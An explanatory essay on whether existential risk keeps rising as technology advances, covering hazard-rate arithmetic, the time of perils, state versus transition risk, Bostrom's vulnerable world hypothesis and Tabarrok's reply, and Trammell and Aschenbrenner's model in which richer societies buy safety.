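# Does existential risk keep rising as technology grows, and can defensive technology outpace harmful technology?

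## The question and how risk over time is measured

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some existential risks are natural, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. Others exist only because of human inventions, such as nuclear weapons and, more recently, engineered pathogens. Writers on humanity's long-term future disagree about the effect of further invention. Some hold that each advance adds to the danger, and will do so for as long as technology advances. Others hold that advances also bring protection and the wealth to pay for it, which can reduce the danger faster than new inventions add to it.

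The worry that technological growth raises existential risk goes back at least to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report of the Club of Rome, according to *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad presents it as a challenge to people who expect the danger to pass. They usually think that risk is high today because recent technology has unprecedented destructive power. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will be higher still. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues the opposite in a passage quoted in the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

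The dispute mixes three questions: whether existential risk has risen so far, whether it must keep rising as technology advances, and whether faster progress raises the total risk that humanity will ever face. Answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, for instance, accept that technology has raised the risk up to now, but argue that the risk can fall later and that faster growth will usually lower the total or leave it unchanged. Someone else might agree that the risk will eventually fall and still want to slow progress, because people now alive will live through the dangerous years.

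Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) illustrates the question about speed with a philanthropist who pays for projects that make scientific institutions work better. Faster science makes people healthier and richer, but it also brings forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful new bioweapons. Clancy argues that judging the grant requires expressing its benefits and harms in comparable units. For existential risk, that means finding a way to add up danger over time.

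### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

The definition of existential risk excludes most disasters, even terrible ones. Thorstad recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second many times worse, and only the second is certain to be existential, since the survivors of the first might rebuild. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, counts extinction as a catastrophe only if it is premature, since humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only from the heat death of the universe. When economists write about surviving forever, they mean avoiding every human-made catastrophe until some natural event ends humanity.

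The hazard rate is the probability per year that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Many published estimates cover a longer period and need converting to an annual rate. In a 2020 book, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If that risk is spread evenly over eighty years, the hazard rate is about 0.23% a year.

To get from yearly rates to a chance of survival, write δ₁ for the hazard rate in the first year, δ₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of surviving the first year is 1 − δ₁. The chance of surviving two years is (1 − δ₁) × (1 − δ₂), and each further year contributes another factor. When δ is small, 1 − δ is almost exactly e^(−δ), where e is the constant 2.718…, and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. So the chance of survival, S, is

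S = exp(−(δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …))

The probability of surviving a period is e raised to the negative of the sum of the hazard rates over that period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the continuous version, which replaces the sum with an integral. They call the integral over all future time cumulative risk. It is not a probability and can be larger than 1. If cumulative risk is 0.05, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving for ever. If it is 1, the chance is 37%, and if it is 5, the chance is under 1%. If it grows without limit, the chance is zero.

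If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, the yearly rates add up to 1 after 1,000 years, which leaves a 37% chance of survival. After 10,000 years they add up to 10, and the chance is about 1 in 22,000. The sum grows without limit, so the chance of surviving forever is zero.

If the rate starts at the same 0.1% but falls by 2% of its value each year, the yearly rates form a geometric series, 0.001 + 0.00098 + 0.00096 + …, which sums to 0.001 ÷ 0.02, or 0.05. The chance of surviving for ever is then about 95%. Nearly all of the danger falls in the first two centuries.

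The table also includes a world that starts ten times as dangerous but improves at the same pace, and one that starts ten times as safe but never improves.

| Hazard rate | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.1% a year, falling by 2% a year | 96% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1% a year, falling by 2% a year | 65% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
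| 0.01% a year, constant | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0% |

For long-run survival, the trend in the hazard rate matters more than its level today. But the world with the low constant rate is much safer over the next century, and for about 5,000 years it remains more likely to have survived than the world that starts at 1%. Some disagreements about technology are really disagreements about which time horizon to consider.

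A falling rate does not guarantee a chance of surviving forever either, because it may fall too slowly. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% a year and drops to half of that after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on. The rate approaches zero, but its sum over the years still grows very slowly without limit. Humanity would have about a 40% chance of lasting a million years, but no chance of lasting forever.

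### The natural baseline

The same formula can be used to put an upper limit on the natural extinction rate, given how long humanity has survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how likely that survival would have been at different rates. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. At a constant extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, a lineage has only a 10% chance of lasting that long, and at higher rates the chance is smaller, so they judge that the natural rate is likely to be below 1 in 870,000 a year. They are nearly certain that it is below 1 in 14,000 a year. This much looser bound uses only the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has certainly existed, and it excludes only rates that would have made surviving that long roughly a one-in-a-million event.

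These bounds might be too low, because only a lineage that survived could count its years of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways. If the ability to do science arises by chance in a single step, correcting for the bias changes the bounds by at most a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if scientific observers were almost certain not to appear early, which they find implausible. They also compared their bounds with the fossil record of other mammals. The highest estimate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is far below the near-certain bound but slightly above the 1 in 870,000 figure, which is better treated as a rough guide than a hard ceiling.

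Natural risk, at about 1 in 870,000 a year, is only a rough estimate, but it explains why the debate is about human-made risk. The 0.1% a year used in the worked examples is 870 times as large. Over a century, natural risk adds up to about 1 in 8,700, while Ord puts existential risk at one in six for the decades to 2100.

No comparable track record exists for human-made dangers, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that estimates of them rely far more on speculation. They use the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the near-certain upper bound on natural extinction risk. But this figure rests on Kennedy's impression of the odds and an assumed one-in-a-thousand chance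 that nuclear war would cause extinction. It is hard to dispute that human-made risk has risen since the days when nobody had the means to end civilization, but how much it has risen, and whether it has gone up or down in recent decades, are matters of judgement.

### The time of perils

If the hazard rate is high now, humanity can have a long future only if the rate comes down. The time of perils hypothesis is that the rate is high now but will later fall permanently to a very low level. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planetary civilizations acquiring world-altering technology. In his account, some set limits soon enough to survive and the rest perish.

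Thorstad models the idea simply, with three numbers: the length of the perilous period in centuries, the risk per century during it, and the much lower risk per century afterwards. If the risk is 20% per century, or about 0.22% a year, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving a perilous period of two centuries, an 11% chance of surviving one of ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving one of fifty. So the hypothesis offers much hope only if the perilous period is short. The risk afterwards also matters, because humanity can expect only about four more centuries if the risk stays at 20% per century forever, compared with nearly a thousand centuries at 0.1%.

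This arithmetic does not show that the hazard rate will fall. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that writers have mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and they try to provide one with an existential risk Kuznets curve, on which the hazard rate first rises with technology and wealth and then falls.

### State risk, transition risk and the speed of progress

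Whether faster progress raises total risk depends on where the danger comes from. A state risk comes from being at a given level of technology and lasts as long as humanity stays there. A transition risk comes from developing a new technology and passes once the technology exists. The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk*, which calls transition risks "step risks", credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One field can contain both kinds, as in virology, where an experiment in a frontier laboratory carries a transition risk and a world in which many people know how to engineer a pathogen carries a state risk.

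The total danger from a state risk depends on how long people are exposed to it. Suppose technology has to pass through a stage in which the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, and that this takes 200 years at the present pace. The stage adds 0.2 to cumulative risk, so humanity has an 82% chance of surviving it. At double the pace, the stage takes 100 years and adds 0.1, and the chance rises to 90%. If progress stops halfway, the exposure never ends and cumulative risk keeps growing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a return to 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the hazards of biotechnology again, and repeating the century enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

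A reader commenting in the thread about Aschenbrenner points out that if humanity is still far from the peak of the curve, speeding up brings the worst years closer. In a model with state risk alone, this cannot raise cumulative risk, provided that the whole path of technology, including protective inventions, speeds up together. But it can raise the risk over the next few decades. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

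Under a transition risk, by contrast, faster progress changes when a catastrophe might happen but not how likely it is. If an experiment has a 5% chance of ending civilization, the chance is the same whether scientists run it in 2050 or in 2100, and it falls to zero only if they never run it. Stagnation is therefore the only safe course, although it is fatal in the long run under a state risk. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* treats the date as decisive for whether progress is worth advancing. An end date set by an outside cause, such as the lifetime of the sun, stays the same however fast people invent, whereas one set by progress itself comes sooner when they invent faster.

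Real technology carries both kinds of risk at once, and nobody has measured the proportion of each. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. They assume that some risky technology already exists, so zero growth is not safe.

### The offence–defence balance

The hazard rate is the sum of the risks from many separate dangers, and an invention may raise one of them while lowering another. For dangers that involve an attacker, the offence–defence balance is how easy a particular kind of attack is compared with defending against it. Analysts usually measure it by relative cost. The balance is specific to each kind of attack, so defenders may have the advantage against a familiar virus but none against a ballistic missile.

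Defences that outpace most kinds of attack are not enough for long-run survival, because the risks from each kind add up. Suppose better defences cut the risk from every danger but one by 2% a year, while the risk from the last one stays at 0.01% a year. Cumulative risk is then infinite again, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is below 37%.

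## Arguments that invention makes catastrophe ever more likely

A single danger that defences never reduce is enough to rule out surviving forever, and several writers have given reasons to expect that invention will keep adding new ones. One of the first was John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that the world was running out of room to expand. Since the eighteenth century, faster transport and communication had let people act on an ever larger scale, and expanding into new territory had eased the resulting tensions. By 1955, the largest technologies affected the whole earth. He feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure.

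He also did not think people could escape by developing only the useful technologies. One of his examples was controlling the climate, which he expected within a few decades. The knowledge needed to weaken a hurricane would also be useful for climatic warfare. Governments that tried to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps five years at a time, and he guessed that any division of research into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten. In his words, "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". A ban would have to be worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts.

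Readers disagree about how much room this leaves for steering technology. The forum post *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann* takes him to mean that any attempt to develop protective technology first is doomed. Clancy replies that a delay of several years, which the essay seems to allow, could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. The post is closer to what von Neumann believed, since he wrote that the separation would have to last. But a delay of a few years can be enough if the matching defence is only a few years behind.

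The fact that useful and harmful techniques cannot be separated also helps defence. Research on pathogens teaches people how to make vaccines, even if vaccine research also teaches them how to make pathogens. The essay gives good reason to doubt that progress can ever be free of danger, but it does not show that danger grows faster than protection. Its ending is mildly hopeful: humanity has come through similar tests before, and its safety will depend on many small, sensible decisions.

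### Destructive power in the hands of small groups

The threat in 1955 came from states. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shifted attention to individuals in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 article in *Wired*. The nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century had required rare materials, closely held information and large facilities. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require little more than knowledge, and that their products might be able to copy themselves, so one release could do unlimited damage. He proposed that humanity give up some lines of research.

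The astronomer Martin Rees made a similar case in *Our Final Century* (2003), stressing that one person's malice or mistake might soon be enough to cause a disaster. He put the odds that present civilization would survive to 2100 at no better than even. Spread evenly over the century, that is a risk of at least 0.7% a year, about three times the 0.23% a year that Ord's one in six implies when spread over eighty years. But Rees's figure, unlike Ord's, includes collapses from which people would later recover.

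### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the most careful statement of this worry. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than care.

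In his main illustration, "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists did not know this when Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery anyway. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with constant surveillance and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses until nobody can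 make a bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world that, like the present one, has three features:

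- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Easy nukes are only one kind of vulnerability. In "safe first strike", only great powers can cause the destruction, but they have strong reasons to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could find and destroy the other's missile submarines, so whoever fired first would escape retaliation. In "worse global warming", huge numbers of people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons such as saving money, and together they cause devastation. This might have happened if the climate had been several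 times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.

A final kind, "surprising strangelets", requires only an honest mistake about a new technology. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons. The bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Their predecessors had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

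The hypothesis is weaker than its name suggests, because it concerns devastation from which humanity could recover. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. That would be far worse than the two world wars. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but sets it aside. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He also denies that a vulnerable world is doomed, since it might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time.

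### The argument from cheaper destruction

Joy, Rees and Bostrom do not set out their shared concern about small groups as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. Technological progress keeps reducing the money, skill and materials needed to cause an existential catastrophe.
2. As these requirements fall, more people become able to cause one.
3. A small but roughly constant share of those people will try.
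4. Protection does not improve fast enough to offset the growing number of attempts.
5. Therefore the hazard rate keeps rising as technology advances.

Suppose a million people can cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.999999^1,000,000, which is almost exactly e^(−1), or 37%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63% a year. In general, if n people each have a small yearly chance p, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−np). The table keeps p at one in a million and varies n.

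| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.005% |

The arithmetic explains why almost universal good will offers little protection, but it assumes that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the method works for nobody and a 10% chance that it gives each person a yearly chance of one in 100,000. The average chance per person is still one in a million, but the chance of catastrophe in the first year is only about 10%, because the method probably doesn't work at all. Uncertainty about future weapons is largely shared in this way, so multiplying an average chance by a large population can greatly overstate the danger.

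Destructive technology can become cheaper without becoming available to more people. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, estimates that the Manhattan Project cost over $20 billion in today's money, and that a modern American thermonuclear bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive yield. Yet Bostrom counts only nine nuclear-armed states more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and no terrorist group is known to have acquired a weapon. Explosive power became very cheap for states that could already make the materials, but the materials stayed out of everyone else's reach. Engineered pathogens are more worrying in this respect, because the main obstacle to making them is skill, which technology can replace.

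The assumption that somebody would try is easier to defend. Bostrom points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy and could not be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Fewer would want to kill everybody. Devastating civilization with weapons that each destroy one city would require many attackers, whereas a sufficiently contagious pathogen might require only one.

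Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk from this kind of technology by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a thousand or a million. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the number probably won't bring it from above the required number to below it.

The argument therefore depends heavily on its claim about protection. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and the number of people able to cause a catastrophe doubles every ten years, humanity has an even chance of lasting 56 years, provided nothing else changes. But if better protection also halves each attempt's chance of success every five years, the hazard rate halves each decade and the chance of surviving forever is over 98%, even though the number of dangerous people grows just as fast. The falling cost of attack doesn't show which case is closer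 to reality, because the same progress may also make defence cheaper.

### Whether the danger must keep growing

Inventions can change how dangerous other inventions are, including much older ones. The urn, taken literally, leaves this out because it suggests that each draw is a separate gamble. If every invention had the same small chance of being a black ball, humanity would eventually draw one, and the yearly danger would grow with the number of inventions per year. But Nielsen concludes that how destructive a technology is depends on everything else a society has. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building rules.

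Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can be temporary. It opens when people discover a dangerous technology, and closes when protection becomes affordable or the technology is lost. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and he thinks nuclear weapons may be a case where no protection is possible. His vulnerable world hypothesis is only that a vulnerable stage will come "at some point", so it is consistent with both a temporary time of perils and endless danger.

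A limited number of dangerous inventions would not guarantee safety either. It would limit transition risk, but the state risk from even one permanent weapon would remain. An unlimited number need not be fatal if society's ability to handle new dangers improves quickly enough.

The historical evidence for a rising trend comes mainly from one technology, nuclear weapons, over the roughly eighty years since 1945. Scholars disagree about how dangerous those years were. Bostrom cites an estimate that nuclear war between the superpowers was more likely than not, but also names prominent scholars who think its probability was always very low. The trend in risk is even more uncertain than its level, since the record fits both a steady rise and a peak during the Cold War followed by a decline.

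Earlier forecasts are also a reason for caution about extending trends. In a 1955 essay, von Neumann expected the crisis to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), an annotated reprint of the essay, notes that nuclear weapons have spread less than people expected in the 1950s and that climate control is still a long way off.

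A long record without a black ball is also weak evidence of safety. Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) estimates from patents and scientific papers that humanity has made between 220 million and a billion inventions. If the true figure is a billion, then at a risk of about one in 1.4 billion per invention, humanity would have had an even chance of surviving this long. But the essay projects that in two centuries people may make three billion inventions a year. At the same risk per invention, the chance of surviving one such year would be 12%. This is an upper limit on the danger rather than an estimate, and the true risk may be zero.

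Nielsen adds that past experience may be a poor guide to a danger nobody understands yet. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and a spark to start a blaze that spread across the planet. He has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how understanding can create a danger that no earlier record would reveal. For the same reason, he does not think the vulnerable world hypothesis can be tested in the usual way. He calls the roughly opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis, and thinks many technology enthusiasts assume it without argument.

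### Tabarrok's reply and the surveillance remedy

Tabarrok replies to Bostrom that faster and broader progress can make humanity safer even if the urn contains black balls. He assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote. In the simplest case, the urn holds one black ball and the white ball that neutralises it. Drawing them one at a time gives a 50% chance of drawing the black ball first, but drawing both together removes the danger. With more balls, drawing several at a time makes an antidote more likely to arrive before or alongside the threat. If the antidote comes later, faster progress shortens the wait. His examples of antidotes to engineered viruses include cheap vaccines, better protective equipment and genetic improvements to the immune system.

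One reader objected that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while defenders may have to protect everyone all the time. Suppose people discover both on the same day, but the weapon is usable after one year and protection takes ten years to reach everybody. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year during the nine years in between, the total risk is about 9%. Doubling the speed of every step would halve that risk, as Tabarrok's argument implies, but discovering both sooner without speeding up deployment would not reduce it.

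Tabarrok replied that an antidote should count as one only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the threat when both arrive together. This definition makes the reasoning in the two-ball case valid, but it also makes it much harder to believe that every threat has an antidote. He conceded that he could not prove that every threat has one to someone who thinks some technologies are incompatible with civilization in any circumstances.

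Bostrom thinks that a general solution to dangers like "easy nukes" would require policing so effective that almost nobody could evade it. He sketches a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He argues that the system might have to be in place before a dangerous discovery, which could leave only days or hours to respond. Dangers like "safe first strike" would, in his view, also require strong global governance, because states themselves would be the threat.

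Tabarrok thinks a world government with these powers would probably increase existential risk. States have carried out many of history's worst mass killings, often against their own people. A global state would want to suppress opposition and any innovation that threatened its position, and would have reason to develop the most dangerous weapons for its own use. He also doubts it would use its powers wisely, since governments already subsidise activities they know are harmful. Even narrow bans can stop the wrong people. A ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would be more likely to stop law-abiding power companies than North Korea.

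Several readers replied that Tabarrok had made Bostrom's position sound like a recommendation. Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives a reason to favour surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He acknowledges the danger of totalitarianism and offers no overall judgement. The readers also pointed out that a pathogen that vaccines or masks could contain would not be a black ball. They are right about what Bostrom wrote, but his definition leaves open whether any real technology fits it, and much of Tabarrok's case against surveillance and global governance still holds. Even a temporary system would need a way to make its operators give up power afterwards, and Tabarrok argued that nobody has designed one.

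Nielsen suspects that there are alternatives to the panopticon, but he also asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He thinks surveillance could be improved because most existing systems have little outside oversight and serve the authorities who run them. He leaves the design of a better system to future work.

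## Economic models in which richer societies buy more safety

Protection such as surveillance, vaccines or a ban on a profitable technology costs money, and richer people can afford more of it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this to argue that the hazard rate can fall even if every advance in technology is dangerous in itself. They start with a hazard rate that depends only on technology, then add a planner who can give up consumption for safety.

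### Risk that depends only on technology

Suppose the level of technology, A, rises without limit, and each level has its own hazard rate, which is always above zero but may go up or down as A rises. Humanity passes through each level once, so cumulative risk is the sum, over all levels, of the hazard rate times the time spent at that level. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level without changing the hazard rates, so it lowers cumulative risk if that risk is finite.

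If cumulative risk is infinite, a temporary burst of progress removes only a finite amount of it, so the chance of surviving forever stays at zero. A permanent change in how technology grows can still help. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and is inversely proportional to the level of technology, A. If A rises each year by 1% of its starting level, the hazard rate falls so slowly that cumulative risk is still infinite. If A instead grows by a compound 1% a year, the hazard rate also falls by about 1% a year, cumulative risk is 0.1, and the chance of surviving forever is about 90%.

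Stopping is fatal in this model, as it is under any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the existing literature assumes the opposite (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a business newsletter, 2026).

While the hazard rate is still rising with technology, an advance can reduce cumulative risk only if it lasts. If technology jumps ahead for ten years and then drops back to its old path, people face the higher level's hazard rate for a decade but reach later levels no sooner, so cumulative risk increases.

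The result also requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it does not, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose protective measures arrive on a fixed timetable and divide an initial hazard rate of 0.1% a year by 4 after one century, by 9 after two, and so on. If dangerous technology multiplies the rate by 1.4 after one century and 1.7 after two (the square roots of 2 and 3), cumulative risk (the hazard rate summed over all time) is 0.2, and humanity has an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. If dangerous technology moves faster and multiplies the rate by 2.8 and 5.2, the hazard rate still falls, but too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

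This simple model also gives no reason to think that cumulative risk is finite. The authors admit that if technology has raised the hazard rate so far, anyone who sped up technology on these grounds alone would be acting on "blind hope".

### A planner who can buy safety

The reason for hope comes from policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a planner who decides each year how much society consumes and how much it gives up for safety. Consumption and the hazard rate are

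C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

- A is the level of technology, which is also the most that society could consume. It grows at a constant rate g.
- x is the share of that maximum that society does consume, between 0 and 1. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning profitable but risky technology.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger.
- α is how strongly technology raises the hazard rate. If α is 1, doubling A doubles the hazard rate, as long as x stays the same.
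- β is how strongly sacrifice lowers it. If β is 2, halving x cuts the hazard rate to a quarter.

They assume α is above zero, which concedes the pessimists' main point that more technology always means more danger without a change in policy. They also assume β is above 1, so spending on safety has diminishing returns. With β at 2, giving up the first 10% of potential consumption removes 19% of the original hazard, but going from 50% to 60% removes only another 9%.

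The key assumption is that β is larger than α. It means a society can always make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. With α at 1 and β at 2, doubling technology while consuming the same amount halves the hazard rate. If β were no larger than α, even this strategy would not lower the hazard rate. Society could escape the risk only by letting consumption fall to nothing, which the paper treats as another way of destroying civilization.

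Consider a planner who is thinking of giving up another 1% of consumption. The cost is the enjoyment that people would have got from it, which is proportional to C^(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ at 1.5, a person who is four times as rich gets an eighth as much from an extra dollar. The benefit is a hazard rate about β% lower, and its worth depends on the hazard rate and on v, the value that the planner puts on civilization's whole future. The planner makes sacrifices up to the point where cost and benefit are equal:

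C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

At first, people are poor, so every bit of consumption matters a great deal, and the hazard rate is too low for sacrifices to achieve much. Giving up even the first 1% of potential consumption isn't worthwhile, so the planner accepts all the risk that comes with new technology, x stays at 1, and the hazard rate grows at α × g a year. As people get richer, a given percentage of their consumption matters less to them, the hazard rate is higher, and they have a better future to lose. Eventually, the planner starts giving up a growing share of potential consumption, and if γ is above 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero, completing the rise and fall known as the existential risk Kuznets curve.

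### Why survival depends on γ

Rearranging the planner's rule gives the hazard rate once sacrifices have begun: δ = C^(1−γ) ÷ (β × v). Consumption keeps growing because technology rises faster than x falls. How the hazard rate changes depends on whether the value of the future grows too.

| γ | Value of the future | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Keeps pace with C^(1−γ) | Settles at a constant level | Zero |
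| Exactly 1 | Rises by a similar amount each year | Falls in proportion to 1 ÷ time | Zero |
| Above 1 | Approaches a ceiling | Falls by a steady percentage a year | Above zero |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assign a value of zero to a life barely worth living and set the consumption level that supports it to 1. With γ at 1.5, a year at four times that consumption is worth 1, a year at a hundred times is worth 1.8, and no amount of consumption brings the value to 2. Since v also has a ceiling, the hazard rate must fall in proportion to C^(1−γ), which here is one over the square root of consumption. If consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite.

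When γ is below 1, more consumption always makes life much better. People care more about the future as it improves, but they also care about the consumption they would have to give up, and the two effects cancel out. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate does approach zero, but its sum over the years grows without limit.

This condition does not depend on the planner's patience. If γ is above 1, even a planner who cares little about distant generations will lower the hazard rate fast enough for survival to be possible. A more patient planner does make sacrifices earlier, and in the model a permanent rise in technology affects policy in much the same way as a proportional cut in the planner's discount rate.

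Studies of labour supply and asset prices generally estimate γ to be above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central estimate. These studies measure how people respond to ordinary differences in income. The argument requires the same pattern to hold in societies many times richer than any that has existed, and there is no evidence on whether it would.

### The calibration

To illustrate the curve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, β at 2, α at 1, and both technology growth and the discount rate at 2% a year. Their model starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 represents the present. The hazard rate today is then about 0.1% a year, a figure they take from the Stern Review on the economics of climate change. This figure is a common assumption, not a measurement. Economists use such figures to give the future less weight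 because everyone might be dead by then, according to the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*.

At today's point on the curve, a 1% sacrifice costs people roughly twice as much as the extra safety is worth to them, so the planner does nothing. The hazard rate climbs to about 0.18% a year over the next 25 years and then turns down. In the long run, it falls at a yearly rate of

(β − α)(γ − 1) ÷ (β + γ − 1) × g = (1 × 0.5 ÷ 2.5) × 2% = 0.4%

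The chance of surviving from the present onwards is about 65%. A fall of 0.4% a year halves the hazard rate only about every 170 years. The formulas imply that more than 90% of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak, and about two thirds of it lies more than a century away. Thorstad illustrated a safe future with a risk of 0.1% per century, which humanity would take more than 1,200 years to reach on this curve.

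A century after the hazard rate peaks, the planner is also giving up about 70% of what society could consume, although people still consume twice as much as they did at the peak. By then, the hazard rate has only fallen back to about today's level. The model therefore does not support leaving technology unregulated, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note. One of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model is by leading to severe regulation sooner.

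They also calculate that a sudden leap putting technology ten years ahead of schedule would remove the next ten years of danger, lowering cumulative risk by 0.011 and raising the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Lasting changes in the growth rate have a much larger effect. Their results imply that permanently doubling the pace of technology would raise the chance of survival from 65% to at least 81%, and that permanently halving it would lower the chance to at most 42%. Part of the benefit of faster growth arrives early, because people who expect a richer future have more to lose and start protecting it sooner.

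If growth slows too much, catastrophe becomes certain again. With these parameters, the hazard rate eventually becomes inversely proportional to the fifth root of technology, so humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Growth by the same amount each year, however large, would not be enough.

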